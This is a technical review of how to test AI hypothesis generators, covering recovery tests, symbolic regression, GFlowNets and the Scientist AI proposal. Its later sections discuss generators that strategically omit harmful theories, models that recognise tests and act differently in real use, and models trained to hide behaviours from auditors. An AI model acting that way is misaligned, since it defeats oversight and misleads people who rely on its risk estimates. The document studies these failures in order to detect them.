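But many of the complex rules are probably longer ways of writing simple ones. Each of two parents either has a trait or doesn't, which makes four combinations, so only 2⁴ = 16 rules give different predictions. Of these, 14 can be written with at most two operators from "and", "or" and "not". The other two, "exactly one parent has it" and its opposite, need four.

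The scoring program merges two rules only if they differ in simple ways, such as the order of their parts. It therefore counts "x and (x or y)" as a different hypothesis from "x", although both are true in the same cases. If a guardrail uses only the rules' predictions, leaving out the longer version does no harm. The omission could matter if the two rules stood for different biological mechanisms, because an experiment on an intermediate step might tell them apart. The 0% is good evidence that the models tend to produce short rules, but weak evidence that they miss rules that make different predictions.

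When Chen and colleagues prompted for rules with an exact number of operators, four of the seven models found at least one complex rule. Grok-4 did best, finding 17% of the complex rules. But GPT-5's overall coverage fell from 38.5% to 30.8%, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 25.6% to 6.4%. The method also used information that nobody has in real use, because Chen and colleagues divided the proposals among levels of complexity in the same proportions as the complete list.

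Allowing more proposals made little difference. In a separate experiment on the hardest genetic puzzles, tripling the proposal limit raised Claude Opus 4's coverage by 1.8 percentage points and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 9.9. Extra proposals can't remove hypotheses that a model has already found, so the drop, at least, must come from differences between runs.

A generator's decision to stop is also an unreliable sign that its list is complete. On a puzzle with 40 admissible rules, GPT-4o stopped after finding nine, as if it had covered them all. Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped at 23 and Grok-4 at 22, both because they judged their lists sufficient.

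Chen and colleagues also built a puzzle from real experiments that disabled six yeast genes one at a time and in pairs. GPT-5 and Grok-4 found every admissible hypothesis, while Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 found none. Judging by the percentages, the list seems to have had only seven hypotheses, so we can't infer much about longer lists from the perfect scores.

### Genetic programming and the full list of short formulas

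Kronberger, Olivetti de Franca and colleagues (2024), in *The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression*, made complete lists of short formulas built from one variable, adjustable constants and six operations. After merging nearly all equivalent forms, they had 80,407 formulas with up to ten symbols and 1,083,803 with up to twelve. They fitted every formula to two real datasets, one on fluid flow through rough pipes and one on the motion of galaxies. Then they ran genetic programming 50 times on each dataset at each length limit and checked whether it found the best-fitting formula.

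It never did. Each run examined up to 25,000 formulas, but only 10% to 20% of those were distinct after simplification. In the pipe data, about half were complicated ways of writing a constant. A single run therefore covered only about 3% to 6% of the shorter list.

These misses could be due to chance rather than a systematic failure to find the best formulas. If each run had picked 3% to 6% of the shorter list at random, there would still be a 4% to 21% chance that all 50 runs missed the best formula. But the program is supposed to search better than chance, and these runs give no evidence that it did so for the best formula.

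Kronberger and colleagues also compared it with a random search that picks formulas from the complete list without repeats. Genetic programming had to examine roughly ten times as many formulas for the same chance of success. This comparison is unfair to genetic programming in some ways:

- The random search started from a list with the duplicates already removed.
- It spent far more computing time fitting each formula's constants. Measured by the number of times each method evaluated a formula on the data, genetic programming was faster.
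- Genetic programming may have found the right form in some runs and fitted its constants badly.
- The length limit ruled out longer formulas that might have led to good short ones. With a limit of 20 symbols, the program found good formulas that simplified to twelve or fewer much more often, though still not the best one.

A more elaborate program, Operon, gave similar results on the pipe data, so the problem isn't limited to the simple program used for most runs.

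Nobody planted a formula in this study, and the best-fitting formula for real data isn't necessarily the true one. But a complete list would be a good source of formulas to plant, because the tester could draw each distinct formula equally often. The tester could also count how many ways each formula can be written. Kronberger and colleagues cite earlier work in which evolutionary search found a function more easily when many expressions represented it. If that holds here, the count would be useful for defining strata.

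Complete lists soon require too much computation. Generating the formulas in one variable with up to twelve symbols took five to ten hours on a desktop computer, but fitting them to the galaxy data took about five days on 320 processor cores.

### GFlowNets and the exact posterior

A complete list also lets a tester calculate the exact posterior and compare a generator's proposals with it. This comparison is especially relevant for GFlowNets, the samplers that the Scientist AI plan builds on. A GFlowNet builds a hypothesis step by step, for example by adding one arrow at a time to an empty graph, and a neural network chooses each step. If the training score is prior times likelihood, a perfectly trained GFlowNet draws from the posterior.

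Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, tested how close a trained network comes to this. They drew 20 random causal graphs with five variables, simulated 100 rows of data from each, and calculated the exact posterior probability of each of the 29,281 possible graphs. They then compared the exact probability of each possible arrow with the share of the GFlowNet's graphs that contained it. They did the same for paths between variables and for whether one variable helps to predict another once all the rest are known. The exact and estimated probabilities were strongly correlated for all three features, and the researchers concluded that the approximation was very accurate.

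This is encouraging, but the features don't show whether the GFlowNet proposes the right graphs. Suppose the exact posterior is split equally between a graph with two arrows, A → B and C → D, and a graph with no arrows. A faulty generator proposes a graph with only A → B half the time and a graph with only C → D the other half. Each arrow has a probability of 50% under both the posterior and the generator, and so do the corresponding paths and predictive links. The generator would get a perfect score on all three comparisons without proposing either plausible graph.

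A recovery test on the same five-variable graphs would be more informative, because any graph the network never produces would lower the score. The sampling ceiling would also be easy to calculate from the exact posterior.

The results were less close on a larger problem. Deleu and colleagues used the same protein-signalling data as the sortability studies, including measurements from experiments that disturbed some of the proteins. They measured how often a method gives a higher probability to an arrow in the accepted graph than to one outside it, with 0.5 expected by chance. An exact calculation from earlier research scored 0.816, while the GFlowNet scored 0.700 and a standard MCMC sampler 0.665. The GFlowNet's margin over chance was less than two-thirds of the exact method's. The accepted graph may be incomplete, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

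They also found that the GFlowNet became harder to train as the amount of data increased. With a lot of data, adding one arrow can change a graph's score enormously, and the network has trouble fitting such jumps. More data normally raises the recovery ceiling, so this generator could fall further below it when the planted hypothesis should be easier to identify.

An experiment on the protein data without disturbances shows why variety needs its own check. A method called BCD Nets came closest to the accepted graph on average, with 18.1 errors against 22.9 for the GFlowNet, though an empty graph would have had only 17. But the 1,000 proposals from BCD Nets contained only two different graphs. The GFlowNet proposed graphs from many equivalence classes, often with several members of the same class, which is much better for a guardrail that needs all the plausible theories. However, it missed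 an equivalence class, found by the MCMC sampler, that scored higher than its best.

### Copying formulas from the training data

A GFlowNet of this kind trains from scratch on each dataset, so it has no earlier examples to copy. Other neural generators train on millions of synthetic formulas and then write a formula for new data within seconds. Researchers can withhold some formulas from that training and check whether the generator still finds them.

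Sato and Sato (2026), in *Can Test-time Computation Mitigate Reproduction Bias in Neural Symbolic Regression?*, trained the generator NeSymReS on 100,000 random formulas with up to five variables. They tested it on 150 formulas whose expression trees, ignoring constants, did not appear in the training data. For each formula, the generator received 100 data points, wrote five candidates, and returned the one that fit best.

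Over 97% of the expression trees it returned were copies from the training data. None of those copies could be right, because the planted trees weren't in the training data and Sato and Sato had chosen the operations so that different trees always represented different functions. If a recovery also has to explain more than 99% of the variation in the outcome, fewer than 1% of the results could have been recoveries.

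The generator fitted the data much better when Sato and Sato drew the test formulas from the training generator without removing any. Most of those formulas had appeared in training. A tester who plants formulas from a generator's own training distribution could therefore get a high recovery rate largely from memorization.

Some of that difference may be due to formula length. There are few short formulas, so a training set of 100,000 probably includes most of them, and removing the training formulas from the test leaves mainly longer ones. Longer formulas are harder to find even without copying. A test that matched the two groups by length would separate the effect of length from that of copying.

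Sato and Sato also tested a similar generator, transformer4sr, in a more realistic setting with up to 1.5 million training formulas and a wider choice of operations. Fewer than 6% of its proposals had new trees. More training data reduced the copying at first but then made little difference.

They offer a theoretical reason why such networks might copy. To choose the last variable in a formula well, the network has to work out the value of everything it has already written. If a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true, a network with a fixed number of layers can't always do this in a single pass once formulas are long enough. The proof doesn't establish how long that is, or that the network will copy instead, so the experiments are the stronger evidence.

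### Whether more search helps

Next, they gave NeSymReS more time and information to write each formula. One method kept 150 candidates instead of five. Another, tree search, tried several continuations of a partial formula and scored the completed results. A third, which they developed, gave a modified network pieces of its earlier formulas that had fitted well. In the table, a close fit means a formula explains more than 99% of the variation.

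| Method | New trees | New trees with a close fit | All trees with a close fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five candidates | 2.9% | 0.7% | 18.3% |
| 150 candidates | 10.0% | 6.3% | 32.6% |
| Tree search | 27.6% | 0.5% | 15.2% |
| Reused pieces | 39.2% | 8.7% | 28.1% |
| Tree search and reused pieces | 57.1% | 12.8% | 36.2% |

The middle column gives an upper limit on the recovery rate, because a recovered formula must have a new tree and should fit closely. The most intensive method raised this limit from 0.7% to 12.8%, but it took two to five hours per formula instead of under a minute. Tree search alone produced nearly ten times as many new trees but no more good ones. Counting new proposals is therefore a poor substitute for checking whether they include the planted hypothesis.

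The right-hand column is misleading in a different way. With five candidates, 18.3% of the formulas fitted closely, but almost all of those were copies and therefore wrong. A tester who scored only the fit would have counted them as successes.

Hints about the answer didn't solve the problem either. In another experiment, Sato and Sato gave a version of the network the planted formula's complexity and symmetries, along with pieces that the formula did and didn't contain. More than half of the resulting trees were new, but only 4.9% of all results were new trees that fit closely.

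### Designing a held-out-family test

Sato and Sato withheld individual trees, so the generator could still have seen similar ones in training. Withholding a whole family is a harder test. For example, the tester could remove every formula that multiplies a sine by an exponential, while leaving sines, exponentials and products in other formulas.

The tester should train two copies of the generator on the same number of formulas, including the family for only one of them. Before planting the family, the tester should estimate its recovery rate from strata of similar length and difficulty and write the estimate down. Suppose the estimate is 55%, the copy trained with the family recovers 60% of it, and the copy trained without it recovers 20%. The first copy's result shows that the family isn't unusually hard. The 35-point gap between the estimate and the second copy's result shows how much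 the estimate overstates recovery for a family that is missing from training.

Withholding one family isn't enough to check the estimate, because some families are more similar to the rest of the training data than others. The tester could divide the hypothesis language into ten families and withhold each one in turn. If the estimates were roughly accurate for nine families and far too high for the tenth, the tester would have reason to investigate how that family differs.

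This design works for generators that take little compute to retrain. A family of ideas is hard to remove from a large language model's training text, so a tester can only keep it out of the prompts, the examples and any later training. A success then shows that the model can propose the family when the tester doesn't supply it, but not that the model could have invented it. A failure is more informative, because the model didn't propose the family even though it may have been in the training text.

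AVICI, a pretrained network for causal discovery, has trouble with internally standardised data, which may reflect a similar weakness. But the experiment that showed this changed how the simulator generated the data, not which graphs it planted, so it didn't test held-out hypotheses. One could test those by training the network only on graphs in which each variable has at most two direct causes, then planting graphs in which some variables have three.

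### How far a recovery rate carries over

HypoSpace's complete lists can show what happens when a tester plants only some of the hypotheses. Suppose the tester had planted only six-variable graphs with up to three arrows and assumed that the recovery rate would be the same for larger ones. The coverage figures for the two groups show how that would have turned out:

| Model | Up to three arrows | More than three arrows |
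|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 71% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 4% | 1% |

The ranking on the smaller graphs predicts the ranking on the larger ones very well. This supports Kahlmeyer and colleagues' argument for choosing the generator that recovers the most known hypotheses. The percentages from the smaller graphs also hold on the larger ones for the three best models, but they are about 30 to 35 points too high for DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.

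The same approach fails on the hardest genetic puzzles. Coverage ranged from 17% to 68% for rules with up to three operators, but it was 0% for longer rules in every model, so the longer rules can't be used to rank the models. This gap may matter less than it appears to, because many of the missing rules repeat shorter ones.

A near-perfect score on small problems doesn't reliably predict performance on larger ones either. GPT-5 covered 99% of the six-variable graphs on the original lists but 71% of the graphs on the list of 160. If a tester planted one of those 160 graphs at random and allowed 160 proposals, GPT-5's expected recovery rate would also be 71%. The number of admissible hypotheses should therefore be one of the features that define the strata, along with the size of each hypothesis.

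The GFlowNet results support applying an estimate to new graphs of the same small size, at least for the probabilities of individual arrows. The protein data give less reason to expect the same accuracy on larger graphs. Sato and Sato's results count most strongly against applying a recovery rate to unfamiliar hypotheses, because their generator failed on new formulas built from operations it had already learned.

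In all of these comparisons, coverage of the larger or less familiar hypotheses was the same or lower. When a tester has to extend an estimate to such hypotheses, the recovery rate on the planted ones is therefore better used as an optimistic limit than as the expected value. Planting a few hypotheses just beyond the original range would show how quickly the rate falls. If it drops from 90% to 50% with one extra operator, the tester has no good basis for estimating coverage of formulas with five more.

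## Omissions tied to content, and generators that recognise a test

Applying a recovery rate to real use also assumes that the generator treats planted and real data alike. That assumption could fail if the generator omits some hypotheses because of their content, but only when the data are real.

In the water-supply example, a generator that makes ten random draws may miss the theory of a poisonous reaction by bad luck, and another run may find it. If its training data contained no reactions of this kind, it may miss all such theories in every run, much as Sato and Sato's generator missed formulas that weren't in its training data. The cause may also be strategic omission, in which the generator leaves the theory out because it would obstruct an objective acquired in training, such as getting the compound approved.

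The guardrail underestimates the risk in all three cases, but each case needs a different test. Repeated runs reveal omissions that happened by chance, and planting hypotheses from the missing family reveals a gap left by training. Neither test is sure to reveal strategic omission, because the generator may propose the theory in every test and withhold it only when someone will act on the answer.

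### How many plants it takes to find a gap

Suppose a generator never proposes a certain 1% of the hypotheses in the target population. A tester who plants 300 hypotheses drawn at random from that population has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of missing that 1% entirely.

A tester can plant hypotheses in the gap and still not notice it. On average, three of the 300 plants fall in the gap. If the generator recovers 60% of the others, the tester also sees about 119 ordinary misses, which look the same as those three.

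The tester has to group the plants by content to notice the gap. If the generator normally recovers 60% of hypotheses, it will miss four in a row only 2.6% of the time, so four misses out of four in one category are good evidence of a gap. The tester needs about 770 random plants for a 95% chance of getting at least four from a category that makes up 1% of the population, but a tester who already suspects that category can plant four hypotheses from it directly. A tester who checks 100 categories with four plants each should expect two or three false alarms, and four more plants in each suspicious category will rule out most of them.

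None of this helps if the gap lies in content that nobody plants, because even 300,000 plants would all miss it.

### What happens when a generator can recognise a test

A generator that recognises planted data can have a high recovery rate and still withhold hypotheses in real use. Suppose it identifies 95% of planted datasets and mistakes 10% of real ones for planted. When it classifies a dataset as planted, it proposes the true theory of harm 90% of the time. Otherwise it never does. The tester measures a recovery rate of about 86% for theories of harm, but the rate in real use is 9%. Planting more hypotheses would make the measured rate more precise without helping the tester estimate the rate in real use.

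This can also happen without any objective. A neural network trained only on simulated data may do well on a tester's simulations but badly on a hospital's records because the records are unfamiliar.

### Evaluation awareness in language models

Researchers have measured a similar ability, called evaluation awareness, in language models and agents built from them. None of the experiments below tested a theory generator built for Bayesian inference, such as a GFlowNet.

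Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 language models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about where a transcript came from. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model gives a random test transcript a higher "test" score than a random real one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and within each closed-source family the newest model did best. On an earlier benchmark they cite, by Needham and colleagues (2025), models scored up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

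These scores measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it would do so unprompted or change its behaviour as a result. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on unprompted recognition, provided the models answer honestly.

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the internal activity of six open-weight models. In every model, they found a layer where a simple linear measure separated test prompts from ordinary conversations, with an AUROC above 0.7. But a judge model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's written answers, and the internal measure barely predicted which answers would show awareness. A tester who reads a generator's explanations could therefore easily miss that it has recognised the test.

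The test prompts also differed from the conversations in subject and style, so the internal measure may partly reflect those differences rather than a concept of being tested. Testers would still have a problem, because a generator could use any consistent difference to tell planted data from real data. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found a similar internal signal and warned that models may readily identify current tests for deception as artificial.

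There is some evidence that the signal affects behaviour. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers strengthened or suppressed it and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. Evaluators have begun to treat a model's awareness of being tested as a reason to distrust their results. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

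### Whether a generator without goals could withhold hypotheses

Strategic omission requires an objective, and the case for Scientist AI is that its training wouldn't produce one. Bengio and colleagues propose to train the Predictor, which estimates how likely statements are to be true, on a fixed dataset and never to reward it for what happens after it gives an answer. Under this method, which they call consequence-invariant training, developers also can't choose between versions of the Predictor by their effects in the world. The training data record most human writing as "this person wrote this", so that the Predictor explains people's goals instead of imitating them.

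*The Case for Scientist AI*, by LawZero, which is developing the system, concludes that this training "does not produce a schemer", meaning an AI that pursues hidden goals.

Critics doubt that any training method can guarantee this, because a network could develop an inner optimiser, a part that pursues a goal training didn't reward. Training would penalise distorted predictions for being less accurate, but only if they appeared during training. It would not correct a network that predicts well in training and distorts its answers only in unfamiliar situations.

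Bengio and colleagues accept that an inner optimiser is a remaining concern, and argue that a dangerous one would be very unlikely. To cause a serious harm, a Predictor would usually have to underestimate risk in a coordinated way across many questions, and very few possible Predictors do that. Their theorem says that

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error before training favours some over others, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. Those values are invented, and the paper supports small values of R and C with theoretical arguments, not measurements.

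The argument is less reassuring about omissions. In the water-supply example, a single missing theory lowered the estimated harm from 5.1% to 0.13%, without coordination across many questions, though an isolated omission like that is more likely to be an accident than a strategy. Training may also be less likely to correct a missing theory than a false one. If a network learns only from feedback on its own proposals, it gets no feedback on a theory it never proposes.

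The theorem covers the Predictor, not the separate generator that proposes the theories. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues write in *The Scientist AI* that this generator doesn't have to meet the same safety standards, because a neutral estimator checks its output. They compare the two to an untrusted prover and a trusted verifier in mathematics. The comparison works for misleading proposals, which the estimator can reject, but not for omissions. An action looks safe if the generator withholds a theory of how it causes harm, whereas a mathematical claim stays unproved if the prover withholds its proof.

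The summary of a talk by Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, says the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. Withholding knowledge would be acceptable if it made the system's answers less confident, but a missing theory can make them more confident.

One possible check is to compare the Predictor's direct answer to a question with the answer it gets by averaging over the suggested explanations. If the direct estimate of harm is much higher than the average, the list of explanations may be missing a theory. This wouldn't help if the Predictor had missed the same theory.

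Even if the argument for Scientist AI is right, it doesn't cover the language models that people use as theory generators today. Developers commonly train those models to imitate human writing and then reward them for answers people prefer, the two practices Bengio and colleagues want to avoid. Until someone measures R and C, testers have good reason to look for strategic omission in both kinds of system.

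### Making planted data look real

The most obvious response is to make planted data hard to recognise. A tester can take a real table, keep the input columns, and replace the outcome with values computed from the planted mechanism. This preserves the real correlations between the inputs, which OpenHypBench loses by simulating every column. However, the tester can plant only a mechanism for the outcome, since the causes of the other columns remain unknown, and a generator that has memorised a public dataset may detect that the outcome was replaced.

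The tester should then check whether the disguise works, for example by training a classifier to separate planted tables from real ones. An AUROC close to 0.5 is encouraging, though the generator may detect differences that the classifier misses. If the generator is a language model, the tester can also ask it directly whether a table is planted. Li and colleagues found that questions that worked well for one model could do little better than chance for another, so the wording matters.

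They also found that small repairs may not be enough. Which model had written the replies in a real transcript explained about 11% of the variation in the "test" scores. They tried to remove this effect by deleting up to nine messages from the end of each conversation and having the judging model write new ones, but the original model still explained 8% to 11%. Similarly, a tester who adds a few realistic details to a simulated dataset may leave many other signs of the simulator.

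### Planting sensitive hypotheses

The tester can also plant hypotheses that a generator might have a reason to withhold. The cleanest way is to use the same numbers twice with different labels, so that higher coolant pressure causes pump failures in one version and giving an AI system more access causes security incidents in the other. If the generator recovers 70% of the mechanisms with neutral labels and 45% with sensitive ones, the labels are affecting its proposals.

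This doesn't show that the omission is strategic, because the sensitive subjects may be less familiar or the developer may have trained the model to avoid them. Several sets of labels matched for familiarity would rule out some of these explanations. The tester also has to guess which subjects the generator would avoid.

Planted hypotheses on sensitive topics may be especially easy to recognise as tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified at least 90% of the transcripts from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, as tests. A generator that recognises the test could pass by reporting sensitive theories there, even if it withholds them in real use. A gap in recovery between neutral and sensitive labels is therefore evidence of a problem, but finding no gap is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

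### Comparing independent generators on real data

With a second generator, a tester can look for omissions without planting anything, so there is no planted data for a generator to recognise. The tester gives both generators the same real data and looks for theories that fit well but that only one of them proposed.

Suppose the second generator proposes 50 theories that fit well, and the first proposes 40 of them. This suggests that the first finds about 80% of such theories. As with faults planted in software, the estimate is too high if both generators find the same easy theories and miss the same hard ones. The tester can also check whether the ten theories the first generator missed share a subject. If all ten predict harm from the same product, the tester should investigate even though 80% is a good score.

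The comparison is less useful if both generators tend to miss the same hypotheses. Two language models can share blind spots, so it would be better to pair a language model with a program that searches formulas mechanically, at least for hypotheses that both can express.

### Positive controls

Each of these methods could fail without the tester knowing, so they are worth trying on a positive control, a generator with a known gap.

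For a program that searches for formulas, the tester could remove the sine operator. Suppose 30 of 300 planted formulas contain a sine, and the intact program recovers 15 of them. The altered program should recover none, and the test should show that sines are the gap. With only three planted sine formulas, the intact program would also have a 12.5% chance of recovering none, so the test would be too small to show the gap reliably.

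The tester has to make sure that the program cannot express the planted formula without the omitted function. If sine is omitted, cosine has to be omitted too, because sin(x) equals cos(x − π/2) and a good scoring rule will count the cosine form as a recovery.

If the generator is a neural network that proposes causal graphs, the tester could withhold one family of graphs from its training, such as those in which a single variable directly affects five or more others. The network may still handle that family by generalising from smaller graphs, so the tester should first give it many datasets from the family and confirm that it does badly. A copy trained with nothing withheld should go through the same test, to show how often the method reports a gap that isn't there. The person who analyses the results shouldn't know which network is which.

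The closest existing study tests auditors of language models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An automated auditor then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

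Using only ordinary conversation, the auditor made at least one correct guess in 35.5% of the audits. The best additional tool, which used another model to write a wide variety of prompts, raised this to 58.0%. The auditor knew there was something to find, so the success rate could be lower in an audit where nobody knows that.

Success also depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues created the hidden behaviour. The best tool worked in more than 80% of audits when the models learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but it helped much less when they learned from examples of it. A tester who uses only one kind of positive control could therefore badly misjudge how well the test detects other gaps.

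The choice of scenarios mattered too. One tool supplied transcripts from a standard set of scenarios, many of them about sabotage. With this tool, the auditor identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17 with conversation alone, but identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60. A fixed set of planted hypotheses could likewise be good at finding some gaps and poor at finding others.

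These models had hidden behaviours in conversation, but none was a theory generator that withheld hypotheses. A tester could build a simple control for that case by adding a filter to an ordinary generator. The filter would delete every theory that a certain product causes harm, but only when the data are real. This generator should score normally on an ordinary recovery test, which would confirm that the test can't detect such omissions. Comparing its proposals on real data with those of an independent generator should reveal the missing theories. If the comparison misses a filter this crude, the tester has little reason to trust it to find a subtler one.
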